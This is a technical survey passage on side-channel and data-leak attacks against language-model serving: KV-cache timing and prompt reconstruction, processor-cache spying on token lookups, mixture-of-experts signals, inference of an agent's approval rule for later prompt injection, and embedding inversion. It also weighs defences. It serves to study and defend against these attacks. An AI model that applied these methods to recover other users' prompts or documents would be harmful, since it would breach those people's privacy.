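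The attacker's request also has to reach the GPU that holds the victim's cache. If a service assigned requests at random to 100 separate GPUs, each guess would have a 1% chance of reaching the right one. Wu and colleagues tested only on a single local GPU and left public clouds to future work. They note that some serving systems send a request to the GPU that holds matching cache entries. This saves computation, but it also directs an attacker's correct guess to the victim's cache.

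Some services also have a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. According to *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system*, a web page that demonstrates these attacks, a stored answer comes back immediately, so the time to the first token drops sharply. An attacker could probably detect this drop over an ordinary internet connection, without knowing the exact wording of the earlier question. A fast answer would reveal that question's topic but not its wording.

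### Reconstructing a prompt from stolen cache entries

*Shadow in the Cache*, by Luo and colleagues, assumes an attacker who already has the cache entries and the model's weights, such as a machine operator or someone who has copied the GPU's memory, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a timing attack. Luo and colleagues argue that the threat remains even when a provider uses confidential computing, because fast services often keep the large KV cache outside the protected memory.

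In the simplest attack, the attacker reverses the calculation that produced an entry. The model computes a token's value vector *v* by multiplying its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. If *W* has an inverse,

*x* = *v* *W*⁻¹

In the first layer, *x* is the fixed vector for one token, so the attacker can look up which token it represents. The attack worked almost perfectly on the original LLaMA 7B. It failed in deeper layers, where *x* mixes information from several tokens, and on most of the newer models, whose matrices are not square.

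The collision attack works on any layer. The attacker runs a copy of the model, tries each plausible next token, and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token usually gives a much closer match. In the basic version, the attacker accepts a token if the distance between its entry and the stolen one is more than three standard deviations below the average for a batch of 256 candidates.

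A wrong candidate passes this test about 0.135% of the time. That sounds negligible, but if the right token is 64th on the list, the test has to reject 63 wrong ones first. The chance of this is

(1 − 0.00135)⁶³ ≈ 0.92

Over 24 such tokens, the chance of no mistakes would fall to about 13%, and every mistake gives the attacker the wrong context for the next guess. An attacker who can submit known text and inspect the resulting cache entries can choose a better threshold. With this improvement, the researchers recovered nearly all the text of 1,000 real chatbot prompts from the first, middle or last layer alone, for all five models whose exact weights they used.

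The attack is weaker without the exact weights. In one test, the attacker had only the public model from which the target was fine-tuned. The recovered text's similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.89 using the first layer, 0.26 using the middle layer and 0.76 using the last. Using LLaMA 7B to attack Llama 2 7B gave scores below 0.1, no better than guessing. A private model with independently trained weights therefore protects its users from outsiders who lack the weights, but not from an operator who has them.

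Because one layer is enough, the attacker needs only 16 KB of cache data per token in the 32-layer example model, instead of about 0.5 MB for all layers.

### Watching token lookups in a processor cache

Running a model on a personal computer keeps prompts away from cloud providers, but another program on the same computer may be able to recover them. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this with a processor cache.

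Before a model can process a token, it fetches that token's row from a large table of vectors. The row number identifies the token. The attack uses an established method called Flush+Reload:

1. The spy program opens the same model file as the victim. The operating system keeps one copy of the file in physical memory, so both programs share it.
2. The spy removes a small piece of every row from the processor cache.
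3. After a short wait, the spy reads each piece again and measures how long this takes.
4. A fast read means that the victim has just used that row, and so has processed that token.

The spy program needs no administrator rights and never sends the model a request, but it must run on the victim's computer and be able to read the model file. If the victim's software loads the file without sharing it, the spy program can sometimes rely on the operating system to merge identical pages of memory.

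Using a GPU often does not prevent the attack, because many programs still look up tokens in the table on the CPU. The researchers' attack worked against all ten programs they tested on a CPU, and against nine of them, including Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio, when a GPU did most of the computation. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which looked up tokens on the GPU.

The model also looks up each token it generates, so the answer appears in the cache one token at a time and in the right order. In one test, the tokens came about 10 ms apart. (The paper gives 10 microseconds, but its reported rate of 100 tokens per second implies 10 ms.) The model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so they appear almost together and in no reliable order.

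The steady rhythm also helps correct errors, because a missed token leaves a gap and a false detection usually falls between two beats. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to repair the answer using these clues, and another to put the prompt's tokens in order using the answer as context.

At first, a standard version of the attack produced about 5.6 million false positives per second on recent Intel processors. The processor detected the memory addresses in the spy's own list and loaded the corresponding rows in advance, so almost every row looked recently used. The researchers fixed this by storing distances from a starting point instead of full addresses. Their main results are based on text that the language models had already repaired, so those results do not show how many false positives remained.

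The researchers tested five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights. Compared character by character with the originals, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar on average and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. Similarity was 80–91% for questions of about 12 tokens, but only 32–34% for prompts of around 200 tokens.

They also report a 99.9% success rate for prompts, using a much looser test that compares only general meaning. At least 96.4% of the long prompts passed this test, even though only about a third of their characters matched. When the researchers ignored the leaked prompt tokens and guessed the prompt from the recovered answer alone, the success rate was still 95.8%. The attack exposes what a conversation is about and most of the answer's wording, but it is much less reliable for the exact wording of a long prompt.

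### Signals from mixture-of-experts models

Many newer language models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but makes the hardware's activity depend on the text. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64 experts per token in each of 26 layers, which allows about 75 million combinations per layer.

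*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies four side channels, two on CPUs and two on GPUs, that reveal how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts. For the prompt, the attacker learns how many tokens each expert handled, but for the answer they learn which experts handled each token, which is far more informative.

In a test with synthetic medical prompts, 353 of the 1,664 experts had clearly different workloads for the common cold and haemophilia. Only 85 differed between liver cancer and colon cancer, presumably because those prompts were more alike. The researchers report a 99.8% success rate for inferring private details in patients' records and 92.8% for reconstructing answers. The first figure is not the share of the prompts' text they recovered, because totals for each expert do not show word order.

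The attacker needs more access than in PROMPTPEEK. On a CPU, the attacker has to use the same core as the victim and share the model's software library. On a GPU, the attacker needs access to the performance counters, which NVIDIA restricted to privileged users after earlier attacks. The attacker also has to run many known texts through the victim's model beforehand to learn which experts they activate.

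Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found a related signal in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for matrix multiplication in recent server processors. To save power, the processor switches off more of this unit the longer it stays idle, so the next AMX instruction takes up to 20,000 extra clock cycles, or 10 microseconds at 2 GHz. A co-tenant on the same core can time its own AMX instruction to learn whether another program has used the unit recently.

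The attack reveals which expert a model chose if the experts differ in how much AMX work they do. Kalyanapu and colleagues report identifying every choice correctly in their test, with no false positives. The attack does not recover the text of a prompt.

The same delays can suggest whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Some models stop computing early when they are confident, and models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The researchers' test correctly flagged 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of others. If 100 of 10,000 candidate examples had been in the training data, the test would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 1,584, so a positive result would be weak evidence that any single example was in the training data.

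The researchers also combined the delays with Spectre, a processor flaw that exposes memory through speculative execution. The combination can leak arbitrary data from the victim's memory, but only at 0.067 bits per second. A 40-character access key would take about 80 minutes to leak, and a 500-word prompt about four days. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants.

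### Inferring an agent's approval rule

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn only which of two rules for asking a person's permission was in the instructions of an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to send messages or change files. An attacker could use this to find agents that act without asking, then target them with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.

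The server had cached the rule before the attack began, but the rule still affected how the model processed the task that followed, including which experts it used. The attacker measured this activity by timing its own turns on the GPU, the method Kim and colleagues developed for identifying models.

In the main test on an A100, the researchers identified the rule with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.82% on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, so the attack can identify the rule even when it can't be inferred from the agent's behaviour.

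These figures depend on strong assumptions. The attacker knew the model, both possible rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had already measured both rules on the same GPU. No third program used the GPU during the attack. The server ran each expert as a separate piece of work, whereas some software combines them in a fixed sequence. Taking the measurements slowed the agent's typical response from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might well notice.

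### Inferring an answer's length from the network

Someone who can observe a user's encrypted internet traffic can estimate the number of tokens in an answer from the response time, without using a cache, because a language model takes roughly the same time to generate each token. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this in *Time Will Tell* to infer the language of a translation.

If an encrypted answer contains 300 bytes of text and takes 3 seconds to generate, and the model needs 0.03 seconds per token, the answer has about 100 tokens, or 3 bytes per token. This ratio and the length of a translation relative to the original both vary between languages. The attacker measures both for each language beforehand and looks for the closest match. Over a network, the researchers identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three translation models.

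The researchers also inferred how GPT-4o, on OpenAI's servers, had classified a text, because its explanations for some categories tend to be longer. This attack succeeded 74.7% of the time over the internet. Differences in answer length affect response time much more than a few cached tokens do, so ordinary network noise is less likely to hide them.

A service could hide an answer's length by making every answer take as long as the longest, but if a typical answer takes 2 seconds and the longest takes 6, most users would wait three times as long. Zhang and colleagues also propose changing tokenizers and prompts to make the lengths more alike.

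### Protecting the KV cache

Giving each user a separate KV cache stops other users from testing guesses against it. The server can do this by including a secret value for each user in the labels it uses to find cached blocks. vLLM offers this as an option called a cache salt.

The main drawback of separate caches is that the server has to compute and store the same text many times. In the example model, a 2,000-token set of standing instructions takes up about 1 GB of KV cache. One shared copy fits easily on an 80 GB GPU, but 100 separate copies would need about 100 GB. *CachePrune* (2026) also warns that limiting reuse to one user's session removes much of the benefit of caching.

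Sharing only the public beginnings of prompts, such as a company's standard instructions, avoids most of this duplication. These instructions must already be public, because Wu and colleagues also used PROMPTPEEK to recover secret templates. Operators can also share any other text that contains nothing private. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a system that does this and found that it handled up to 2.66 times as much work as one with stricter separation. However, the software could mistake private text for harmless text and share it.

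Delaying cached answers until an uncached answer would have been ready removes the time difference. At the rate Sun and colleagues measured, this would add about 0.12 seconds for a 2,000-token prefix. The server would still save computation, but users would lose the faster response. To stop PROMPTPEEK, the server would also have to stop prioritizing requests that match the cache, which would make caching less efficient. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues suggest prioritizing a request only if it matches at least two extra tokens, so that an attacker would have to guess several tokens at once.

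Encryption protects against someone who can read the cache itself. Luo and colleagues consider ordinary encryption too slow for caches of tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and propose a lighter method, KV-Cloak. For a block of keys *K*, the server stores

*K′* = *S* *P* *K* *M*

*P* puts the tokens in a new random order for each block, and *S* and *M* are secret matrices that disguise the numbers. The random order does not affect the answer, because each key already contains its token's position. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders. The method usually adds less than 1% to response times, but the secret matrices must stay in protected memory. It does not protect against PROMPTPEEK, because reusing a disguised entry still changes when the server answers.

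### Protecting against the hardware attacks

The defences against the hardware attacks are more specialized:

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a separate copy of the model file for each program | Token lookups | Loading 17% slower in llama.cpp; nearly 32% more memory with two or more copies running | The operating system may merge identical pages again |
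| Let only approved programs share the model file's memory | Token lookups | Not measured | Programs for running local models do not yet offer it |
| Reserve part of the processor cache for the model | Token lookups | Less cache for other programs | Usually unavailable on personal computers |
| Switch AMX off whenever a core changes programs | GATEBLEED | 2–12% more power | Needs support from the system's software or firmware |
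| Apply the approval rule outside the model | PolicySniff | A separate program has to check each action | That program needs reliable information about what the user has authorized |

Reading the entire token table for every lookup would also hide which row is used, but for Llama 3.1 8B this would mean reading about 1 GB per token, which is too slow for most personal computers. Doing the lookup on a separate GPU, as Transformers does, stops the published attack with much less overhead. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attack on the GPU's cache might eventually get around this defense.

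### What providers do now

Wu and colleagues reported PROMPTPEEK to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. When they published the paper, only ByteDance had acknowledged the leak, and they were still discussing changes with SGLang.

OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot cache the beginnings of prompts and reuse them in their commercial services. This does not leak data between customers as long as each customer can reuse only its own cache entries. But a company may buy access through a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under a single account. The provider then cannot tell those customers apart and may let them share a cache.

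Promptfoo's *side channel*, a page in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, summarizes a study called *KeyPooling* that found cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations. All five deliberately pooled their customers, so the result does not show how common the problem is. A company that sends confidential prompts through a reseller should still ask whether it shares an account with the reseller's other customers.

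## Exposure of retrieval databases

A retrieval-based chatbot adds company documents to each prompt, so those documents pass through the same caches as the user's words. The database that supplies them has its own index, memory and files, which can leak separately.

A leak from a retrieval database can reveal that it contains a particular document, for instance that a law firm holds a file on a certain merger. It can also reveal which document the system retrieved for a question, and therefore something about the person who asked. The most serious leak gives an attacker the document's text or its embedding.

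### Reusing a document anywhere in the prompt

In a retrieval system, a user's own instructions or earlier conversation usually come before the document. This order defeats the guessing attacks on shared KV caches, which is why the time difference that Sun and colleagues measured fell from 17.68 ms to 0.06 ms.

Newer software such as LMCache and CacheBlend restores the signal. It stores a document's cache entries in blocks of, for example, 256 tokens and loads the full blocks wherever the document appears in a prompt. Because the entries depend on the text before them, the software recomputes some of them for the new prompt, along with those for any tokens left over after the last full block. This is still faster than recomputing the whole document.

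With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the first token of the answer took an average of 8,120 ms if the document was not in the cache and 7,656 ms if it was. An attacker who sees the faster time can infer that someone recently retrieved the document, but not who. The difference was statistically significant over 30 measurements (*p* = 0.025), but this only weakly supports Sun and colleagues' claim that an attacker can definitively establish that the document was recently retrieved. The attacker also can't simply repeat the test, because the first attempt caches the document.

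The rest of their attack, SpliceLeak, targets the user's private text just before a document the attacker already knows. The attacker first estimates how long that text is. In the researchers' measurements, each full block added about 38.6 ms and each leftover token about 0.13 ms, so 1,000 tokens (three blocks and 232 leftover tokens) would add

3 × 38.6 + 232 × 0.13 ≈ 146 ms

The attacker then sends filler text, a guess at the last private token, and the document. According to Sun and colleagues, a correct guess makes the stored entries match the surrounding text more closely, so the server recomputes less and responds sooner. The attacker keeps that token and guesses the one before it.

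| What the attacker had to find | Model | Tasks | Fully recovered | Median time difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value in a known template | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 30 | 358 ms |
| One value in a known template | LongChat-7B | 30 | 30 | 446 ms |
| Last 10 tokens of a secret template | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 50 | 104 ms |
| Last 10 tokens of a user's own text | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 15 | 104 ms |

The perfect scores in the last two rows show that the time difference was easy to measure, not that an attacker could recover arbitrary text. For each token, the researchers tested 21 candidates three times each and made sure the correct one was among them. A real attacker would need a language model to suggest the correct token, and the attack would stop if the model missed it even once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a user's free text might require 100 or more candidates per token.

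The explanation is also open to doubt, and the attack needs independent replication. In one test with a known template, a wrong guess at a patient's illness took about 1,155 ms and the right one 98 ms. The researchers say the wrong guess broke the match from the start of the prompt, but an ordinary prefix cache behaves the same way. In the other tests, the filler differed from the victim's text, and it is unclear why one matching token should make the document's entries fit. They also describe their length estimate as exact to the token in one place and within 30 tokens in another, although the guessing stage needs the exact length.

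Even if the explanation is right, the attacker must use a server that shares its cache between customers, know which document the victim retrieved, and act before the server discards it. The researchers ran the tests on their own machines with light simulated traffic.

Separate caches for each customer would stop this attack too. To let customers keep sharing cached copies of public documents, Sun and colleagues propose padding private text to a whole number of blocks. They measured a delay of under 5 ms, but they used blocks of 16 tokens, which need 7.5 tokens of padding on average. Blocks of 256 tokens would need about 127.5.

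They also propose recomputing the same amount of the document whether or not a guess is right. With this change, the right guess went from being 104 ms faster to 9 ms slower. They consider the signal gone, but a patient attacker might still detect it if the right guess is consistently 9 ms slower.

### Watching the search

Comparing a question's embedding with every embedding in a large database would be slow, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest embeddings without checking them all. A common index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each embedding to several similar ones. The search starts at a fixed point and keeps moving to embeddings closer to the question's. Its path depends on the question, so its running time and memory accesses could reveal information about the question.

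There is little evidence that search timing leaks anything useful. Many databases only mark a deleted record as deleted and leave its embedding in the graph, where searches still pass through it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) measured a small effect on search time in an index of 1,000 embeddings. A search took 34.8 microseconds with the deleted embeddings in place and 33.3 after the researchers removed them from the graph.

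The researchers suggest that a remote attacker could use this to tell whether a company had really deleted a record. That seems unlikely over a network, because the difference is only 1.5 microseconds, and Sun and colleagues found that a difference of 60 microseconds was indistinguishable from noise. The attacker would also need measurements from before the deletion. The experiment did not identify a retrieved document.

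The evidence is stronger for attacks that observe which records a search returns, but the attacker must control the server or see its activity. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies databases that encrypt documents, embeddings and questions but let the server see the identifiers of the returned records. The identifiers can be meaningless numbers, as long as the server can recognize them when they reappear.

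Records about similar subjects tend to appear in the same query results. The attack measures how strongly two records are connected by dividing the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If queries 1, 2 and 5 returned record A and queries 1, 2 and 3 returned record B, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The attack uses these scores to group the records. To label the groups by subject, the attacker needs outside knowledge, such as the subjects of a few records or the share of the database that each subject makes up.

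When the attacker knew the subjects of 1% of the records, the attack assigned the right subject to 84.3%, 64.9%, 47.0% and 27.8% of records on four datasets. When the attacker knew only each subject's share, the attack assigned the right subject to 66.9% of the records in a collection of news articles and 68.1% of the questions about them. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, since that collection has four subjects. The attack recovers no text, but revealing that a patient keeps asking about cancer may still be harmful.

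An operator may learn more from disk reads. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called FrT that infers which embeddings a search fetched from the storage pages the search read. It also cites attacks that recovered about 85% of queries when the attacker already knew around ten of them. Those attacks targeted keyword search, where the same word always matches the same documents, so their success rates may not carry over to searches by meaning.

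### The pgvector flaw

pgvector is an extension that lets the database PostgreSQL store and search embeddings. In February 2026, its developers fixed CVE-2026-3172, a flaw that let a database user obtain data from other tables or crash the server.

The error is in the code that builds an HNSW index with several processes at once, which work on the index in shared memory (*pgvector 082 and the trouble with parallel hnsw*). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-3172 Detail* (2026), classifies the flaw as an integer underflow and an out-of-bounds write. An underflow occurs when a program subtracts a larger number from a smaller one in a format that has no negative numbers. In a 32-bit format, 8 − 12 gives 4,294,967,292. A program that took this for the space left in a buffer would write far past the end. In the Ollama flaw, by contrast, the program read too far. NVD does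 not explain how the overflow exposes other tables.

The flaw affects versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. The rating assumes that the attacker has an ordinary database account and can reach the server over a network. According to EDB's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026), an advisory from a PostgreSQL vendor, the attacker must send specially crafted queries.

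Someone who only types questions into a chatbot normally has no such account. The flaw is more dangerous for a company that gives customers or departments separate accounts on a shared server and relies on PostgreSQL's permissions to keep them out of each other's tables.

Neither NVD nor OSV describes a demonstration, so it is unclear how much data an attacker could obtain or whether they could choose which table it came from. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, reports that the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 26 February.

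pgvector released the fix in version 0.8.2 the same day. Some Linux distributions took longer. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) still marked the packages for versions 24.04 and 26.04 as needing evaluation on 4 March. Debian's *CVE-2026-3172* listed the package in its "trixie" release as vulnerable, while newer branches had the fix. Operators who can't update could build indexes with a single process, which should avoid the flaw because it arises only when several work together, but large indexes would take longer to build.

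### Turning a leaked embedding back into text

An attacker can often reconstruct some or all of a text from its embedding, a process called embedding inversion. This puts text at risk even at some companies that keep only embeddings, believing that these seemingly meaningless lists of numbers protect the original.

The best-known method for reconstructing text from embeddings, vec2text, uses two language models trained on pairs of texts and their embeddings. The first turns a stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding, and the second model compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. This correction step is repeated. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a replication study, identifies the repeated corrections as the main advance over earlier methods, which tried to reconstruct the text in one step.

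In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows how often it reproduced the whole text, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
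|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health figures may be high because many of the questions share the same wording, such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes also did not test how well the attack guesses without an embedding, so how much of the success comes from the leak is uncertain. The rates are probably not an upper limit, since the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction. The original 2023 study, in its best configuration, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

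An attacker has to train the method separately for each embedding model, which took about 62 hours on five GPUs for OpenAI's. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests of the trained method, a single round of correction took 30.7 ms per embedding and was almost as good as twenty rounds, so one GPU could process a million embeddings in under nine hours.

Longer texts are much harder to reconstruct because the embedding stays the same size however much text it represents. Chakraborttii and colleagues inverted GTR embeddings of Wikipedia passages of up to 512 characters and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which is 1 if two texts contain the same words in the same order and 0 if they share none. The average was 0.207, about half the 0.417 that Elaasar and Lopes measured on short Wikipedia texts with the same embedding model. Even embeddings dominated by random noise scored about 0.073, because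 vec2text then produces generic sentences that share common words with the original.

A poor reconstruction can still contain sensitive details. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places in 98 biographies of living people. In invented medical records, they recovered half of the patients' surnames and 28% of the diagnoses, but no birth dates or record numbers. The reconstruction score on real intensive-care notes was close to zero. Training the method on medical text raised it to only 0.077, but also comparing several candidate wordings during reconstruction raised it to 0.232. An attacker with a leaked embedding of an ordinary passage should therefore expect to recover its subject and some names, but not a faithful copy.

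These results apply to attackers who know the embedding model. Chakraborttii and colleagues claim that this knowledge is unnecessary, but their evidence is weak. They reconstructed texts from GTR embeddings with a tool made for GTR, then used three other models to check that the reconstructions resembled the originals, which does not test an attack on an unknown model. When they applied the same tool to OpenAI's embeddings, the ROUGE-L score was 0.020, lower than for pure noise.

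Some newer methods need less preparation. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), Zero2Text needs no training or leaked texts, but the attacker must be able to send text to the victim's embedding model. The paper finds that all the earlier attacks it surveys require access to the model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes a method for attackers who can't query the model or collect many pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore makes inversion harder but not impossible, and most companies use a public model. An attacker can also narrow down which model was used from the length of a leaked embedding, since OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers and Mistral's model produces 1,024.

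Deleted documents are also at risk. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 records from the database ChromaDB and could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file on disk, although the normal interface no longer showed them. An attacker would need access to the server's storage or a backup to do this. Many databases also store each passage as readable text beside its embedding, and an attacker who obtains that text does not need to invert the embedding.

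### Protecting a retrieval database

If each customer has a separate index, one customer's search never touches another's documents. The main drawback is memory use. According to Rathee and colleagues, an index of a million embeddings takes 640 MB, so 1,000 customers with one each would need 640 GB. Keeping the indexes on disk reduces memory use to about 8 MB each, or 8 GB in all. Documents that several customers use must also be stored once for each customer. Separate servers would have protected customers against the pgvector flaw, but separate indexes on one PostgreSQL server would not have.

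Employees of a company often share an index but have permission to read different documents. The system should check permissions first and search only the documents that the employee may read. If it instead finds the ten closest documents and then removes eight forbidden ones, the employee receives two and can infer that the database holds others on the subject. Checking first can slow the search. If an employee may read only one document in a hundred, the search may have to examine about 1,000 candidates to find ten it can return.

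Neither measure protects the data from whoever runs the server. To do that, the company has to disguise the embeddings, and simple disguises fail. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying every embedding by a secret number is useless, because an attacker can rescale them all to the same length. Chakraborttii and colleagues tried rotating the embeddings with a secret matrix. This reduced the ROUGE-L score of the reconstructions to 0.073, but the score returned to 0.215 once they reversed the rotation, and the server has to store the matrix somewhere. The smallest amount of random noise they tested lowered the score to 0.083, but the search then found only 55.8% of the right results.

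Encryption that lets the server compare distances keeps searches fast, but the server can still observe them. According to *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), an encrypted index of this kind reveals the path of each search and the links between records. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack worked even on a system with such encryption.

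Oblivious search also hides which parts of the index a query reads. It stores the index in an oblivious RAM (ORAM), which reads extra data with every request and keeps moving records to new random locations, so that the locations read reveal nothing about the query. Several recent systems run the search inside a trusted execution environment, such as an SGX enclave.

| System | What it hides | Embeddings | Time per search |
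|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Reads from the server's storage | 10 million | Over 1 second |
| Compass in a trusted execution environment | Reads from disk | 20 million | About 160 ms |
| Onyx | Reads from disk | 20 million | 12 ms |
| O2N2 | Reads from storage and from protected memory | 1 million | 1.37 ms |

The Compass and Onyx figures come from Rathee and colleagues, and the last row comes from *O2N2* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). All four systems found about 90% of the right results, but the datasets differ, so the table does not show that O2N2 is faster than Onyx. Onyx handled about 70 searches per second on a single virtual processor, which would be enough for many internal chatbots. Onyx does not hide accesses within the protected memory, and Li and colleagues warn that an operator can observe these through page faults or cache timing.

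Oblivious search protects a document only until the database returns it. Its text then enters the prompt and the model's KV cache, where an attacker may still be able to detect it if customers share that cache.

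## Encrypted memory, separated hardware and hidden memory layouts

Most of the defences described so far each address one kind of leak. An operator can also protect everything on a machine by encrypting data in memory and on the connections between chips, or by giving each customer separate hardware. More modest measures aim to make stolen memory harder to use, by scrambling the layout of the weights, or slower to take away, by limiting outgoing traffic.

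### Confidential computing on a GPU

Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and data on the network, but programs normally work on readable data in memory, where the machine's operator can see it. Confidential computing is supposed to keep the operator from accessing that data while the program runs. NVIDIA first offered it on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and kept it in newer Blackwell GPUs such as the B200.

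The GPU can't do this alone, so the model server has to run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls this feature TDX and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The process below follows a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and a study of the H100 from IBM and Ohio State University by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

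1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The GPU closes off a protected region of its own memory. According to ACM Queue, one firewall keeps the CPU out of this region and another keeps out neighbouring GPUs.
3. The CPU starts the confidential virtual machine, which contains the model server and NVIDIA's driver.
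4. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out from their messages. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. The customer checks signed proof of what is running, which is called attestation.
6. The GPU starts accepting work.
7. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and clears its memory.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. To send the GPU a prompt, the driver encrypts a copy and places it in a bounce buffer, an unprotected part of main memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it inside the protected region. Answers travel the same way back. The encryption also adds a tag that reveals any change to the data, and both sides count their messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if someone sends it again. Someone who records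 traffic on the PCIe connection, as in the Hermes attack, gets only ciphertext.

### What attestation proves

Every GPU that supports confidential mode contains a secret key, burned in during manufacture, and a chain of certificates linking this key to NVIDIA. During attestation, the GPU signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash (a short number calculated from the contents) of a piece of firmware or a setting. The customer's software compares these hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The CPU signs a similar report about the software the virtual machine loaded. If anything differs, the customer can withhold the weights and prompts.

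The check matters because confidential GPUs also have a development mode, in which encryption works but the performance counters are accessible. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) warns that a GPU in this mode marks itself as ready for work without waiting for attestation. Attestation would fail, but a customer who skipped it could load a private model onto the GPU with the counters exposed.

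Attestation identifies a program but doesn't assess its quality, so a vulnerable version of Ollama would pass if it was the version the customer expected. The customer also has to trust NVIDIA's design, which is hard for outsiders to inspect. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, the open parts of the driver and intercepted messages.

### Encrypted memory and access-controlled memory

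Publications disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the GPU's own memory. Wang and Oswald list memory encryption among Hopper's features. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, also describe the memory of Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs as access-controlled but unencrypted. NVIDIA's own documents support this reading for Hopper:

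| Location of the data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe connection to the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Not applicable with one GPU per virtual machine |
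| GPU memory | Access-controlled only | Access-controlled; no encryption stated | Traffic to the memory chips encrypted |

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The B200's last entry is the least certain. NVIDIA's release notes describe the three products in almost the same words, but mention encrypted traffic to video memory only for the RTX PRO 6000. That difference is probably deliberate, but the omission doesn't prove that the B200 lacks this encryption.

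The location of the memory probably explains the different treatment. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. Hopper GPUs and the B200 use HBM, which is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package to probe the memory would very likely destroy the chip.

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. The RTX PRO 6000 GPU encrypts its memory traffic, but HBM is much faster than that card's memory. VentureBeat puts HBM bandwidth at about 8 TB/s per GPU in a Blackwell GB300 system and 22 TB/s in the next generation, Rubin. One core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, so 8 TB/s would take about 575 cores. Dedicated circuits would do far better but still use chip area and power.

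NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of connected Rubin GPUs. That would cover more chips, but the claim does not establish whether their memory is encrypted.

### Measured slowdowns

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had eight B200s and an Intel processor with TDX.

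| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
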